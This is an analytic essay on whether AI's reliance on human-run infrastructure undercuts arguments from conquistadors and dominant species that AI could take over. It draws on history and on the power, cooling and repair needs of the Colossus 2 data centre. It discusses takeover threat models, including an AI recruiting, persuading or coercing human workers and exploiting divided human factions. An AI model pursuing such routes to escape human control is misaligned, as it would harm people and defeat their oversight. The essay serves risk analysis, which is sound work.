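# AI's dependence on human infrastructure and the comparison with conquerors and dominant species

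## The argument from conquest and dominance, and the objection to it

Some researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) could become capable enough to take control of the world from people. They argue partly by comparison with earlier cases. A few hundred Spaniards brought down the Aztec and Inca empires. Humans, who are weaker than gorillas but cleverer, now decide whether gorillas survive. Contact arguments like these use what happened when unequal societies or species met to predict how AI and humans will fare.

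The dependence objection is that contact arguments fail, or at least weaken, because AI relies on infrastructure that people run. Conquerors are usually pictured as bringing or making what they need, but AI runs on computers that people build, power and repair, and it would stop running if people stopped doing this work.

### Two versions of the contact argument

The version about conquest comes from Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, a post for the research group AI Impacts. Daniel Kokotajlo took three cases from the early sixteenth century: Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean. Each had between 168 and roughly a thousand European soldiers, and each beat states far larger than his own force. Kokotajlo says the basic idea probably came from an earlier online comment by a user called JoshuaFox.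 As a list of premises, the argument goes like this:

1. Small groups of Europeans quickly overpowered much larger societies.
2. They held a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they entered and fought among themselves. Their lead in technology and in strategic and diplomatic skill was real but modest.
3. Advanced AI could have at least as large a lead over humanity.
4. AI would not lack anything else that the Europeans needed in order to win.
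5. So an AI takeover that starts from a small base is less far-fetched than it sounds.

"Takeover" here means that AI systems gain lasting control over what happens to humanity, whether or not people survive or still work. Kokotajlo does not state premise 4, that AI would lack nothing else that mattered, but any argument from precedent needs something like it. He says his cases prove nothing about AI, but he uses them to challenge the idea that AI could win only with godlike technology such as swarms of self-replicating nanobots.

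The version about dominance is much older. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler published a letter in a New Zealand newspaper, half in jest, predicting that machines would leave humans "the inferior race", as Wikipedia's *Samuel Butler (novelist)* recounts. Alan Turing expected machines to take control too, according to Russell, in *How Not to Destroy the World with AI*. The gorillas came later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), observed that their fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that human fate could come to depend on a machine superintelligence in the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called this the "gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In outline:

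1. Humans have power over gorillas because of their brains, since gorillas have the stronger bodies.
2. AI may come to surpass humans in general intelligence.
3. When two kinds of being share a world, the more intelligent one ends up deciding what happens to the other.
4. So what happens to humanity would come to depend on AI.

Richard Ngo, in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), calls this the "second species" argument and makes it part of a longer argument with four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves; those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; the goals will conflict with human ones; and the AIs will then gain control of humanity's future. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most mental work.) Contact arguments bear only on the last claim. Cortés's conquest of Mexico is evidence, of a sort,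 about whether an AI that wanted to rule people could do so, but not about whether an AI would want to.

Even people who like these comparisons don't put much weight on them. Carlsmith, who thinks the second species argument is the most succinct case for worrying about AI, calls it "very far from airtight logic". *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) looks for historical reference classes from which to forecast the danger, but grants that superhuman AI has no real precedent. A comparison, or a flaw found in one, can raise or lower the estimated probability of catastrophe, but neither can settle the matter.

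The argument is still in use. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky compared humans to ants while promoting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Nate Soares. In an interview quoted in Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he said that people who put up a skyscraper on top of an ant heap aren't trying to kill the ants. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarizes the book's first premise as the claim that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to. A review in Lawfare counts whether it could among the questions the book leaves open.

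The most prominent restatement of the argument in 2026 is *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Amodei (2026) asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser should make of this "country of geniuses". He thinks that if the country chose to, it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He admits that the analogy is imperfect, because AI systems might have a much wider range of motives than people do.

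### The dependence objection

The analogy is imperfect in another way. Amodei defines powerful AI as having no physical body apart from the computers it runs on. The country's neighbours therefore own and staff its power stations, make the chips that serve as its citizens' brains, and control access to every building where those citizens live.

The ant comparison has the same problem, since people don't need ants to build a skyscraper. Humans don't need gorillas either, although the two cases seem closer because the weaker party produced the stronger in both. Campanella (2024), in *Which AI Risks Matter?*, points out that the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise, by pure chance, to the human line. But once humans existed, they needed nothing further from gorillas. If anything, gorillas now depend on humans. A 2016 press profile of Bostrom, reposted by Afflictor, sums up the gorilla comparison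 by saying that an inferior intelligence will always depend on a superior one for its survival. At present, however, AI depends on humans, no matter how clever it becomes.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give the objection in detail in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They suppose, for the sake of argument, that superintelligent AI arrives, and ask how one species has wiped out another. They find three ways: competing for the same resources, hunting or over-consuming the other species, and changing the environment. They argue that AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply its energy, raw materials, chips and networks. AI could treat humans as superfluous only if mining, shipping and other logistics, power plants, chip factories, data centres and internet cables all ran without them. They expect such an economy to take a long time to develop,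 with many points at which people could intervene.

The objection is compatible with most of the argument's premises. Someone who holds it can agree that small groups of Europeans beat large states, and that AI might out-plan and out-negotiate people as thoroughly as Cortés did the Aztecs. But they think the comparison fails because AI needs people to keep it running, while the Europeans did not need their opponents for that. In the dominance version, the objector can agree that human brains explain human power over gorillas, and that AI may surpass those brains. They dispute the general rule that the more intelligent party ends up in charge, which they say holds, if at all, only between parties that can each live without the other.

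Richards and colleagues also have a separate objection to that rule, which would apply even if AI did not depend on humans. Less intelligent species have sometimes destroyed more intelligent ones. The spread of plants in the Late Devonian changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction, and many of the animals that died were presumably more intelligent than plants.

People who make the dependence objection disagree about how much it proves. The blog Economics from the Top Down (2023) goes furthest, claiming that without a body that can sustain and copy itself, AI poses an existential risk of "precisely zero", and that the worst that can happen is that a program misbehaves and someone unplugs it. It argues that only eons of evolution have been shown to produce such a body. This is weak support for a risk of zero, because it covers only what has happened so far and ignores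 the possibility that an AI without such a body might get people to maintain the hardware it runs on. Richards and colleagues claim only that extinction by a rogue AI is very unlikely. A post by AI Impacts makes a still narrower claim. Responding to Yudkowsky's image of everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second, it argues that an AI that did this today would be killing itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate this objection in their chapter *We'd Lose*, where one of the questions they take up is "How can AI threaten us when it's stuck inside a computer?" According to Fortune's summary, Amodei answers that a hostile AI country could get humans to do its bidding and, failing that, could build robots or take over equipment already connected to networks.

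### What AI runs on

Physically, an AI model is a very large file of numbers and a program that does arithmetic with them. The arithmetic is simple, but there is so much of it that it runs on AI accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time. Many accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens.

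A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers. A large one for AI holds many thousands of accelerator chips in racks, with cables to link them and equipment to supply them with electricity. Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, so the building also needs pumps, fans and chillers. If the cooling fails, the chips have to shut down.

The electricity usually comes from a power grid, which includes power stations, high-voltage lines, transformers that step the voltage up and down, and control rooms. The wires store almost no energy, so operators must constantly match supply to demand. A grid also contains many parts that break, and people make and install the replacements.

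Chips are made in factories called fabs. A fab starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, and builds circuits on it layer by layer, using lithography machines that project each layer's pattern with light. Designing a chip and making it are separate businesses. Google designs its own accelerators, for example, but it and other AI companies rely on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make their chips, as Cotra and Lee discuss in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Fabs in turn depend on other industries, including the specialised mines that supply high-purity quartz. AI Impacts notes that each step has only a few key firms, and that much of what their engineers know is not written down.

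The AI production stack is everything from the mines to the machines that maintain the data centres. AI needs some parts of it more urgently than others. A running data centre needs electricity and cooling now, but it needs a chip factory only when its chips wear out or its owner wants more.

### Three outcomes that the debate runs together

"Could AI beat us while it still needs us?" is hard to answer partly because people mean different things by "beat".

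People who compare AI to conquerors may mean a takeover in which humans go on working. Kokotajlo described something like this in 2020. In his scenario, humans with AI advisers defeat humans without them, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers, with obedient humans putting down the rebellions of the rest. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who is generally sceptical about fast automation, allows that an AI could in theory run a whole society by giving instructions to people who wear cameras and earpieces, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. The AI would still depend on people completely in this outcome, so the objector has to show that workers could use that dependence to stop it, not just that it needs them.

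The objection applies more directly to human extinction. An AI with long-term plans has a reason not to kill the people who keep it running, but this protects people only if the AI cares about its own future and judges its situation correctly. Otherwise, it could destroy both them and itself. AI Impacts accepts that an AI without long-term goals might not mind destroying itself, but replies that such an AI would also have less reason to seek power. That seems right, though it doesn't cover an AI that wrongly believes it can manage without people.

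Estimates also distinguish takeover from extinction. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), guesses that if misaligned AIs (AIs that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions) took over, about half of all living people would die in expectation, and the chance of extinction would be around 25%. He attributes most of the extinction risk to the AIs' industrial expansion, which assumes that industry no longer needs human workers. Before that point, he notes, the AIs might find it useful to keep some human allies.

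AI rule that lasts without people requires what Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that, with all their infrastructure, could keep running and multiplying if every human died. Dependence on humans is by definition an obstacle to this, and the disagreement is over how long that dependence will last. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not end within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years. Cotra distinguishes self-sufficiency from takeover. She writes that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would stop running too, but that they could plausibly take over and stay in control while still relying on humans for key physical tasks.

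### Needing someone and answering to them

Richards and colleagues say that people are as fundamental to AI's existence as oxygen-producing plants are to ours, and conclude that a superintelligence would presumably try to preserve humanity. The comparison is a good one, but it gives their conclusion little support. Humans would die without plants, but this gives plants no control over what humans do. We cut down forests, breed wheat to suit ourselves and keep the plants we find useful. If people were to AI as plants are to people, AI would have a reason to keep some of us alive, but that wouldn't determine how many of us it kept or under what conditions.

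Plants lack leverage, the power to withhold something another party needs. Power-station crews can strike, whereas an oak can't withhold its oxygen until the logging stops. But whether people could use their leverage against an AI depends on factors such as whether they would notice that there was something to resist, whether enough of them would act together, and whether the AI could find replacements. AI Impacts thinks an AI would struggle to persuade or coerce everyone with the relevant skills, because there are so many of them in so many countries. Being so spread out might also make it hard for them to organise against the AI.

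To judge the dependence objection, then, a reader has to answer roughly these questions, in this order:

1. Were conquerors and dominant species really independent of those they overpowered? If Cortés also lived off the people he was conquering, AI looks less unusual.
2. What, specifically, does AI need people for?
3. If those people stopped work, how long would AI keep running?
4. Does AI's need for people give them leverage?
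5. Could AI get the labour anyway, by paying, persuading or threatening people?
6. Which human tasks would machines have to take over before the need ended?
7. Once machines could do those tasks, how fast could an automated industry grow?
8. What could someone measure now to tell whether the dependence is shrinking?

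## Checking whether conquerors and dominant species were independent

Conquerors were less independent than the dependence objection supposes. Hernán Cortés took two years to conquer Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. For most of that time, he ate food that local people grew, slept in houses they lent him and fought beside local soldiers who far outnumbered his own. His success shows that needing local people is not enough to stop a takeover. It matters, though, that most of the people he relied on were not the people he was attacking.

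### Who fed Cortés

Cortés marched inland in 1519 with 300 Spaniards, 50 warriors from the coast and 17 horses. Mexico had no draught animals or wheeled vehicles, so 200 porters carried his equipment, according to HistoryNet. Towns along the road, some of which paid tribute to the Aztecs, fed the column for two weeks.

Cortés then reached Tlaxcala, a confederacy of four provinces that the Aztecs had surrounded but never absorbed, and Tlaxcala attacked him. According to *Xicotencatl*, by Ross Hassig, a historian of Aztec warfare, the fighting left Cortés with about 250 Spaniards, not all of them fit, and about ten horses, all wounded. Food and weapons were running low. Hassig thinks Cortés would inevitably have lost if the war had gone on. Tlaxcala's rulers stopped it because their own losses were heavy and they saw how useful the Spaniards could be. Spanish guns, crossbows and cavalry could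 break up an enemy formation, which armies with ordinary Mexican weapons rarely managed to do to each other. With the Spaniards on their side, the Tlaxcalans might beat the Aztecs. Their general, Xicotencatl the Younger, ignored four orders to cease fire and gave in only when part of his army went home.

The alliance gave Cortés tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country, food and a refuge, as the archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021). He soon needed the refuge. From November 1519 Cortés lived in Tenochtitlan as a guest of the emperor Moctezuma, whom he had taken hostage. In the spring, while Cortés was away at the coast, his deputy massacred people at a festival and the city revolted. The besieged garrison wrote to Cortés that they would all die unless Moctezuma called off the attack, according to a letter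 excerpted in the American Historical Association's *Cortes Learns of Revolt in Tenochtitlan*. Cortés returned to find the streets in revolt and no market open, as one of his soldiers, Bernal Díaz del Castillo, recalled in a passage reproduced in Fitch's *The Death of Moctezuma* (2004).

Lockhart's translation of the *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 23* gives an account of what came next, originally written in Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. After four days of fighting, the Spaniards stayed shut inside their quarters for seven days. Then some of them ran out, grabbed stalks of unripe maize and ran back in. Soon afterwards they fought their way out of the city at night. By the time the survivors reached Tlaxcala, Hassig counts more than 865 Spaniards and 1,000 Tlaxcalans dead. The people Cortés was trying to rule had food he needed, and they withheld it and came close to destroying his force.

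A second supplier, Tlaxcala, saved Cortés. Díaz, in an extract in Fitch's *Spaniards Learn That the Tlaxcalans Continue to Support Them* (2004), says that 440 Spaniards were left, all wounded and without gunpowder. In the first Tlaxcalan town they came to, people gave them food only in exchange for gold or precious stones. The Tlaxcalan nobles then took them in, and they stayed for five months. The Aztecs invited Tlaxcala to destroy the foreigners. *La que pudo haber sido traición* (Juárez, 2020) gives several reasons why the Tlaxcalans refused: they thought it cowardly to break an alliance after a defeat, they had no guarantee that the Aztecs would keep the peace they offered, and Cortés had supposedly promised them a share of whatever he conquered. But they now asked for more in return, namely, according to Hassig, lordship over three other cities, at least two of which were already allied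 with them.

Cortés needed ships to attack Tenochtitlan, which stood on an island in a lake. The Tlaxcalans cut the timber for thirteen brigantines (small warships) and carried the pieces overland to Texcoco, a lakeside city where Cortés had found another ally. In a letter to the king, excerpted in Fitch's *Cortes Constructs Brigantines as Crucial Weapon* (2004), Cortés says that more than 8,000 local people worked every day for fifty days to dig a canal from the shipyard to the lake. That is more than 400,000 days of labour, which would have taken his own force of about 900 Spaniards well over a year.

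For the final assault in May 1521, Kokotajlo gives Cortés about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allies. On those figures, Spaniards made up roughly one per cent of the army. In the letter extracted in Fitch's *Spaniards Assault Tenochtitlan* (2004), Cortés himself reports more than 80,000 allies in a single attack. According to Kirkus Reviews, the historian Matthew Restall estimates that there were 200 native soldiers for every Spaniard, the top of Kokotajlo's range, and that the combined force was four to five times as large as the enemy's. These numbers are all too rough to rely on heavily, because people in the sixteenth century used such figures as rough estimates, a point that Grunberg (2022) makes against Restall in *Cuando Moctezuma conoció a Cortés*.

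Historians disagree about who was in charge of this army. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, denies that a few outnumbered Spaniards brought down great empires with stunning speed, and his later book on Cortés goes further. According to Cañizares-Esguerra's review of the later book, *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, Restall argues that the Tlaxcalans chose the route to the capital and planned the massacre at Cholula that Cortés took credit for, and that the final siege was a war among local noble factions. Bernard Grunberg thinks this is bad history. He lists errors in Restall's figures and insists that Cortés saw the resentment of Aztec rule and built a policy of alliances on it. But Grunberg also says that Cortés needed those allies for soldiers, food, materials, knowledge of the territory, porters and labour. Both sides therefore agree that Cortés could not do without the coalition,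 and this matters more for testing the objection than whether he controlled it.

The army that beat the empire for Cortés was 99 per cent Mexican. People who use him as a precedent for AI therefore can't say that a few hundred Spaniards beat an empire, though people who object to the comparison can't say that conquerors supplied themselves either. It is still surprising that the Spanish one per cent ended up ruling the rest.

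The Spaniards gradually came to need their early allies less. Xicotencatl was hanged in 1521, supposedly for desertion. Hassig doubts the charge and notes that Cortés by then had his ships and the support of Texcoco, so he relied less on Tlaxcala's goodwill. In 1560 the city of Huejotzingo, another early ally, wrote to the king of Spain to beg for lower taxes. It had once paid 2,050 pesos a year, and royal officials now wanted 14,800, plus maize. The Council of Huejotzingo's *Letter to the King of Spain* describes how its people fed and clothed the Spaniards, carried their wounded and gave them wood and pitch for the boats. The councillors had good reason to exaggerate, but the other evidence supports the general picture. The appeal failed. Cortés had needed Huejotzingo forty years earlier, but by 1560 Spain had other towns and soldiers and no longer had an Aztec empire to fear.

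### Pizarro and Albuquerque

Francisco Pizarro depended on his targets even more directly. In 1532 he seized the Inca emperor, Atahualpa, with 168 men, and for months, as Kokotajlo describes, he stayed alive by giving orders through his prisoner. The Spaniards lived off the storehouses of food and cloth that the Inca state kept along its roads. The Incas didn't cut off these supplies, even though they were under attack, because the orders came from their own ruler. Later Pizarro also relied on peoples who resented the Incas. The Huanca of the central highlands gave him food, llamas and porters, and kept careful accounts on knotted cords, which they later used in a Spanish court to claim a reward.

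In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and besieged fewer than 200 of them in Cuzco. He wiped out several relief columns but couldn't take the city. One difficulty was keeping his own army supplied, because many of his soldiers were farmers who had to go home to plant.

Afonso de Albuquerque's case looks less like conquest by a small group cut off from home, since Portugal sent him more reinforcements than Spain sent the other two. But he also needed local help. Timoji, a Hindu corsair, encouraged him to attack the port of Goa in 1510 and brought ships and men. Within months the army of Bijapur, the sultanate that had held Goa, drove the Portuguese out of the city. The monsoon then trapped their fleet in the river, where the crews ran so short of food that they ate rats. Bijapur had no way to stop more ships from leaving Lisbon, however, and once the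 weather allowed the fleet to leave the river, it collected reinforcements who had come from Portugal and retook Goa in November.

### An empire of hired soldiers

The East India Company, an English trading firm, is the clearest case of dependent newcomers who came to rule. In India it relied on Indians for nearly everything, including its army. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive led about 3,000 men, some two-thirds of them Indian, against perhaps 50,000 under the nawab (ruler) of Bengal. Most of the nawab's men never fought, because Clive had made a deal with one of their commanders, Mir Jafar. The Jagat Seths, the richest bankers in Bengal, had fallen out with the nawab and supported the plot against him.

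Eight years later the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. From then on the Company could pay Indian soldiers with Indian money and use them to secure more territory to tax. When it needed cash before taxes came in, it borrowed from Indian bankers, whom it usually repaid. By the early nineteenth century it had well over 100,000 Indian troops.

Those troops could have ended the Company's rule by refusing to serve, and in 1857 many of them tried. Indians then outnumbered Europeans in the Company's forces by at least five to one. Most of the Bengal army, the largest of its three armies, mutinied or had to be disarmed. But the Madras and Bombay armies mostly stayed loyal, and the British raised new regiments in the Punjab, brought soldiers from overseas, and crushed the rebellion by 1859. The Company lost India to the British government, which ruled it for another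 ninety years.

Part of a workforce on which rulers depended completely withdrew its labour on an enormous scale, but failed to remove them because the rest didn't join. This case should trouble anyone who thinks that AI's need for workers would protect humanity, since AI too would face a workforce spread over many employers and countries. The objector can reply that the Company could bring in British soldiers to fight the Indian ones, and that those soldiers, unlike AI, could stay alive on the voyage without anyone's permission.

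### Newcomers who starved

None of this shows that dependence is harmless. Kokotajlo argues that he didn't cherry-pick his three cases, since the conquistadors had few failed attempts. But other Europeans who crossed the Atlantic in small numbers fared much worse.

The English founded Jamestown, in Virginia, in 1607 with 104 men and boys. Only 38 were still alive by January, and they had survived largely on maize from the Powhatan, the alliance of peoples who lived around them. Relations later broke down, and in the winter of 1609 the Powhatan stopped trading and attacked colonists who left the fort to look for food. Of the 200 to 300 people inside, about 60 were alive in the spring, and some had eaten the dead. In June 1610 the survivors gave up and sailed for home. On the lower river they met a fleet from England carrying a new governor, more settlers and a year's food, and the governor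 ordered them back to Jamestown.

The Powhatan had exploited the colony's weak point for months and would have succeeded if that fleet had arrived a few weeks later. In 1622 they killed 347 colonists, more than a quarter of the total, but by then even that wasn't enough to end the colony, because England kept sending more people.

The English colonists at Roanoke, on the coast of what is now North Carolina, were not resupplied in time. About 107 men settled there in 1585 and soon depended on their neighbours, the Secotan, for food. The Secotan had little to spare after a dry season. The English came to suspect a plot, killed the Secotan leader Pemisapan and left shortly afterwards with a passing English fleet. A second group, of about 115 men, women and children, landed in 1587. Their governor, John White, went home for supplies, and England's war with Spain kept him there for three years.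 When he returned in 1590, the settlement was empty, and he found the word "CROATOAN", the name of a nearby island and its people, carved on a post. The colonists may well have gone to live with the Croatoan. If so, dependence ended their colony but did not necessarily kill them, and they presumably had to live by their hosts' rules.

The Norse camp in Newfoundland, part of the region they called Vinland, also failed, but for a slightly different reason. Norse sailors were cutting wood there in 1021. The Icelandic sagas describe a few dozen to about 160 settlers who traded with the local people, fought them and left after about three winters because they expected endless attacks, though they liked the land. The settlers could hunt, fish and keep cattle, so they didn't need local help to feed themselves, but they had too few people to hold a hostile coast. Their base in Greenland probably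 had only some hundreds of inhabitants at the time and couldn't send enough of them. The Norse also had no guns, and iron swords gave them a smaller advantage than Cortés had.

These cases are hand-picked, so we can't estimate a success rate from them. But they do show that needing local help has ruined some newcomers and hardly slowed others, so the need alone doesn't predict much.

### Living off other species

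Humans rule many species they can't live without, and food crops are the clearest example. Rice, wheat and maize provide around half of the calories people eat. About three-quarters of the leading food crops do at least somewhat better with animal pollinators, although those three cereals don't need them. If these crops and pollinators vanished, most people would starve within a year or so.

Working animals make a better comparison with human workers, since a horse does a job and can stop doing it. In the autumn of 1872, influenza spread among horses across North America. Most of the horses in an affected city could not work for a week or two. Freight piled up at the docks, and men pulled carts and streetcars. When fire broke out in Boston that November, firemen had to haul some of their engines by hand, and much of the business district burned down. The outbreak did about as much damage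 as a general strike would have. But the horses had no demands, so nobody had to offer them anything, and they went back to work when they recovered. US farms had around 26 million horses and mules at the end of the First World War, but about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and trucks had taken over the work.

The objector therefore can't claim that controlling others requires being able to live without them. But unlike people, horses can't organise a strike, so human rule over livestock is only weak evidence about whether AI could rule people.

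### Butler's clover

In the same year as the horse influenza, Samuel Butler discussed the dependence objection in his novel *Erewhon*. The narrator finds a country whose people destroyed most of their machines centuries earlier, and he reads the treatise that persuaded them to do it. Its author expects machines to develop until they dominate humans, and considers the objection that machines can't be a rival form of life because they can't reproduce without us.

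Butler answers with the example of red clover, which sets seed only if bumblebees (his "humble bees") carry its pollen. He writes, "The humble bee is a part of the reproductive system of the clover," and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system because it needs the bee. In the same way, people who build machines could be part of the machines' reproductive system. He adds that few machines make others of their own kind, but plenty make machines, and that it is a mistake to look for a single reproductive centre in something so complicated.

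Butler was clear that this would leave the machines dependent on people. His author hopes the machines will treat people kindly for that reason. He thinks they will rule us "with a rod of iron" but won't eat us, because they will want us to look after them and their young. He also thinks people couldn't simply stop using machines, since humans deprived of every tool and scrap of clothing would be extinct in six weeks.

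Butler's argument shows that reproducing through another organism is ordinary, so machines' inability to copy themselves is no reason to think that they can't multiply or evolve. But the argument falls short on control, because bumblebees visit clover for nectar without knowing that they are making more clover, while people who build machines know what they are doing. In the novel, people read the treatise, fight a civil war over it and smash the machines, so Butler's own story supports the objector's point that people could turn against them. Still, people who build machines for wages or profit, each for reasons that have little to do with the combined result, can behave much like the bees.

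### What was different about the conquerors

The table grades each case by what the dependent party needed, who held it and whether the holders could keep it back.

| Dependent party | What it needed | Who held it | Could they withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés in Tenochtitlan, 1520 | Food, a way out | The Aztecs, his targets | Yes; they did, and nearly destroyed him |
| Cortés in Tlaxcala, 1519–21 | Refuge, food, labour, troops | Enemies of his targets | Yes, but they would have faced the Aztecs without him |
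| Pizarro | Stores, porters, troops | The Inca state, then peoples who resented it | Yes, but the captive emperor ordered his subjects to obey |
| Albuquerque | Ports, food, reinforcements | Local allies and Portugal | His enemies could, for a season |
| East India Company | Soldiers, taxes, credit | Indians of many regions and trades | Partly; most of one army out of three revolted |
| Jamestown, 1609–10 | Maize | The Powhatan | Yes, until English ships arrived |
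| Roanoke | Food, supplies from England | The Secotan, then England | Yes; neighbours ran short and war held up the ships |
| Norse in Vinland | More settlers | Greenland | Greenland had too few to send |
| Humans | Food, pollination, animal power | Crops, livestock, bees | No |

Despite these cases, the objection is partly right, because conquerors could eat, heal, have children and receive reinforcements without the consent of the people they were conquering, and those people could not switch them off.

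Cortés needed a great deal of food, but a Spaniard could live on whatever Mexicans ate, and could buy, beg or steal it in any town that grew maize. When the Aztecs shut him in, he lasted long enough to escape. Healing depended even less on other people, since nobody had to make spare parts for the wounded. Díaz reports that they rested in Tlaxcala and began to recover, apart from four who died and some others who never got well. The Spaniards also had some protection against smallpox, which many Europeans had survived in childhood. The disease reached central Mexico in 1520 and struck both sides, as Kokotajlo points out in reply to readers who thought it explained everything. According to Hassig, it killed both the new Aztec ruler and Maxixcatl, Cortés's main supporter in Tlaxcala.

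Having children made little difference to the Spaniards in a two-year war against the Aztecs, though it mattered for holding the country afterwards. They weren't independent in having children either, because they had brought few women. Tlaxcalan nobles gave them more than 300 of their daughters to seal the alliance, and the Aztecs had no say in this.

Kokotajlo writes that the conquistadors were cut off from resupply, which was roughly true of Cortés when he landed but not later. In early 1521 four ships came from Santo Domingo, in the Caribbean, with 200 Spaniards, 80 horses, weapons and ammunition, according to Juan de Torquemada's chronicle, *Monarquía indiana*. Cortés reminded his men before the siege that they had entered Texcoco with no more than forty horses; they now had 86. The Aztecs had no navy on the coast, so they couldn't stop the ships.

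Above all, the Aztecs had no way to disable Cortés's whole force at once. They had to kill or capture armed men one group at a time. On 30 June 1521 they captured 68 Spaniards in one battle, and many of Cortés's allies left. Several lake towns had also changed sides during the siege. Cortés lost men and allies, but the remaining Spaniards could still function as well as before, whereas a whole data centre stops at once without electricity.

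This difference is real, but it is partly a difference in speed. Starvation disables people slowly, but the Powhatan came within weeks of starving out the English at Jamestown. The difference also depends on treating humanity as a single party. An AI that targeted everybody would have no outside ally to shelter it, as Tlaxcala sheltered Cortés, and no outside base to send it supplies, as Santo Domingo sent him ships. But the people of Mexico weren't a single party in 1519. They spent two years helping Cortés against one another, though all of them would be paying Spanish tribute within a generation. An AI with a few companies or governments on its side would be in much the same position as Cortés, for as long as they thought somebody else was the target.

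## Listing what AI needs from people

Cortés could get food, shelter and soldiers from any town that would help him. An AI needs electricity, cooling, spare parts and new chips, and some of these come from a single company or town. This list starts with Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, because regulators, opponents and satellite analysts have watched it closely.

The Colossus 2 data center belongs to SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX formed in 2026 after buying his AI firm, xAI. Anthropic also uses it. *Colossus 2* (2026), an estimate by the research group Epoch AI based largely on satellite images, puts the electricity going into the site's computers at 946 megawatts and the site's cost at $35.8 billion. The site's chips have about as much computing power as 1.1 million H100s, the Nvidia accelerator that many AI companies relied on in 2023 and 2024.

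### Electricity and fuel

A data centre typically draws about 1.3 times as much power as its computers do, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. At that ratio, Colossus 2 would need about 1.2 gigawatts at full load, enough for more than a million American homes.

The local grid couldn't supply that much as soon as xAI wanted it, so the company bought an old power station across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, installed gas turbines there, many of them on trailers, and sent the electricity to Memphis. *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy-data firm Cleanview, counted about 59 turbines in May 2026 and found that Colossus 2 had no utility power. When opponents asked a court to shut the turbines down, xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. By July regulators had counted 69, with a total capacity of about 1,775 megawatts,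 according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. Colossus 2 has since connected to the public grid as well, adding nearly a gigawatt of demand, according to The Nashville Focal's *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026).

For a time, one of the world's biggest AI sites ran without the grid, but it still needed many people. Turbines of this kind turn roughly 35 per cent of the energy in gas into electricity. At full load, the site would burn about 280 million cubic feet of gas a day, or about a quarter of one per cent of US production. It needs drilling crews, pipeline operators and compressor mechanics to supply that gas. Other people rent out the turbines, inspect them and make their parts.

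Computers already do most of the routine work of running power stations and grids. In the United States, only about 40,000 people operate power plants or direct the flow of electricity, while around 120,000 install and repair power lines. These workers are spread over some 3,000 utilities, and a crew from one can help another after a storm. The equipment comes from fewer places, with three companies making most of the world's large gas turbines. Cleanview reports that Musk went to a fourth, Doosan of South Korea, for another 1,900 megawatts.

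A large site also needs equipment to cover gaps and sudden swings in power. Data centres usually keep diesel generators for backup, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains. Training an AI makes the load jump up and down, because thousands of chips start and stop work in step. Batteries can smooth out these swings. A satellite image from July 2026 showed 720 of Tesla's container-sized Megapack batteries, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*.

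### Cooling and water

Once a rack of servers draws more than about 20 to 30 kilowatts, air can't carry the heat away fast enough, so operators pipe liquid to the chips (Cruzes 2026, *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*). Colossus 2 releases the heat through large outdoor fan arrays and air-cooled chillers. In September 2025 the site had 121 of these chillers, which Epoch AI thought could support 200 megawatts, and it has added many more since.

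Cooling with air saves water but uses more electricity, and it requires many fans and pumps. Software can set a pump's speed, but technicians have to maintain the equipment and replace worn parts such as pump seals. The older Colossus 1, a few miles away, relies on cooling towers, which shed heat by evaporating water. The Greater Memphis Chamber describes an $80 million plant to recycle up to 13 million gallons of wastewater a day for Colossus and other industrial users. The plant would clean the water with bacteria and ceramic filters, so its operators would have to keep the bacteria alive and the filters clear.

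### Server repair and networks

In a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips, some hardware is always broken. xAI's *Associate Data Center Operations Technician* (2026), a job advert for Memphis and Southaven, describes the work of technicians who install racks and servers, fix faulty cables and power supplies, track spare parts and return hardware to its makers. They must be able to lift 35 pounds, squeeze into tight spaces and work up to 50 feet off the ground. Applicants need a high-school diploma but no experience, because senior staff train newcomers. The company's *Electrical Commissioning Technician* advert is for a more skilled job, testing a new building's electrical systems and finding the causes of any faults.

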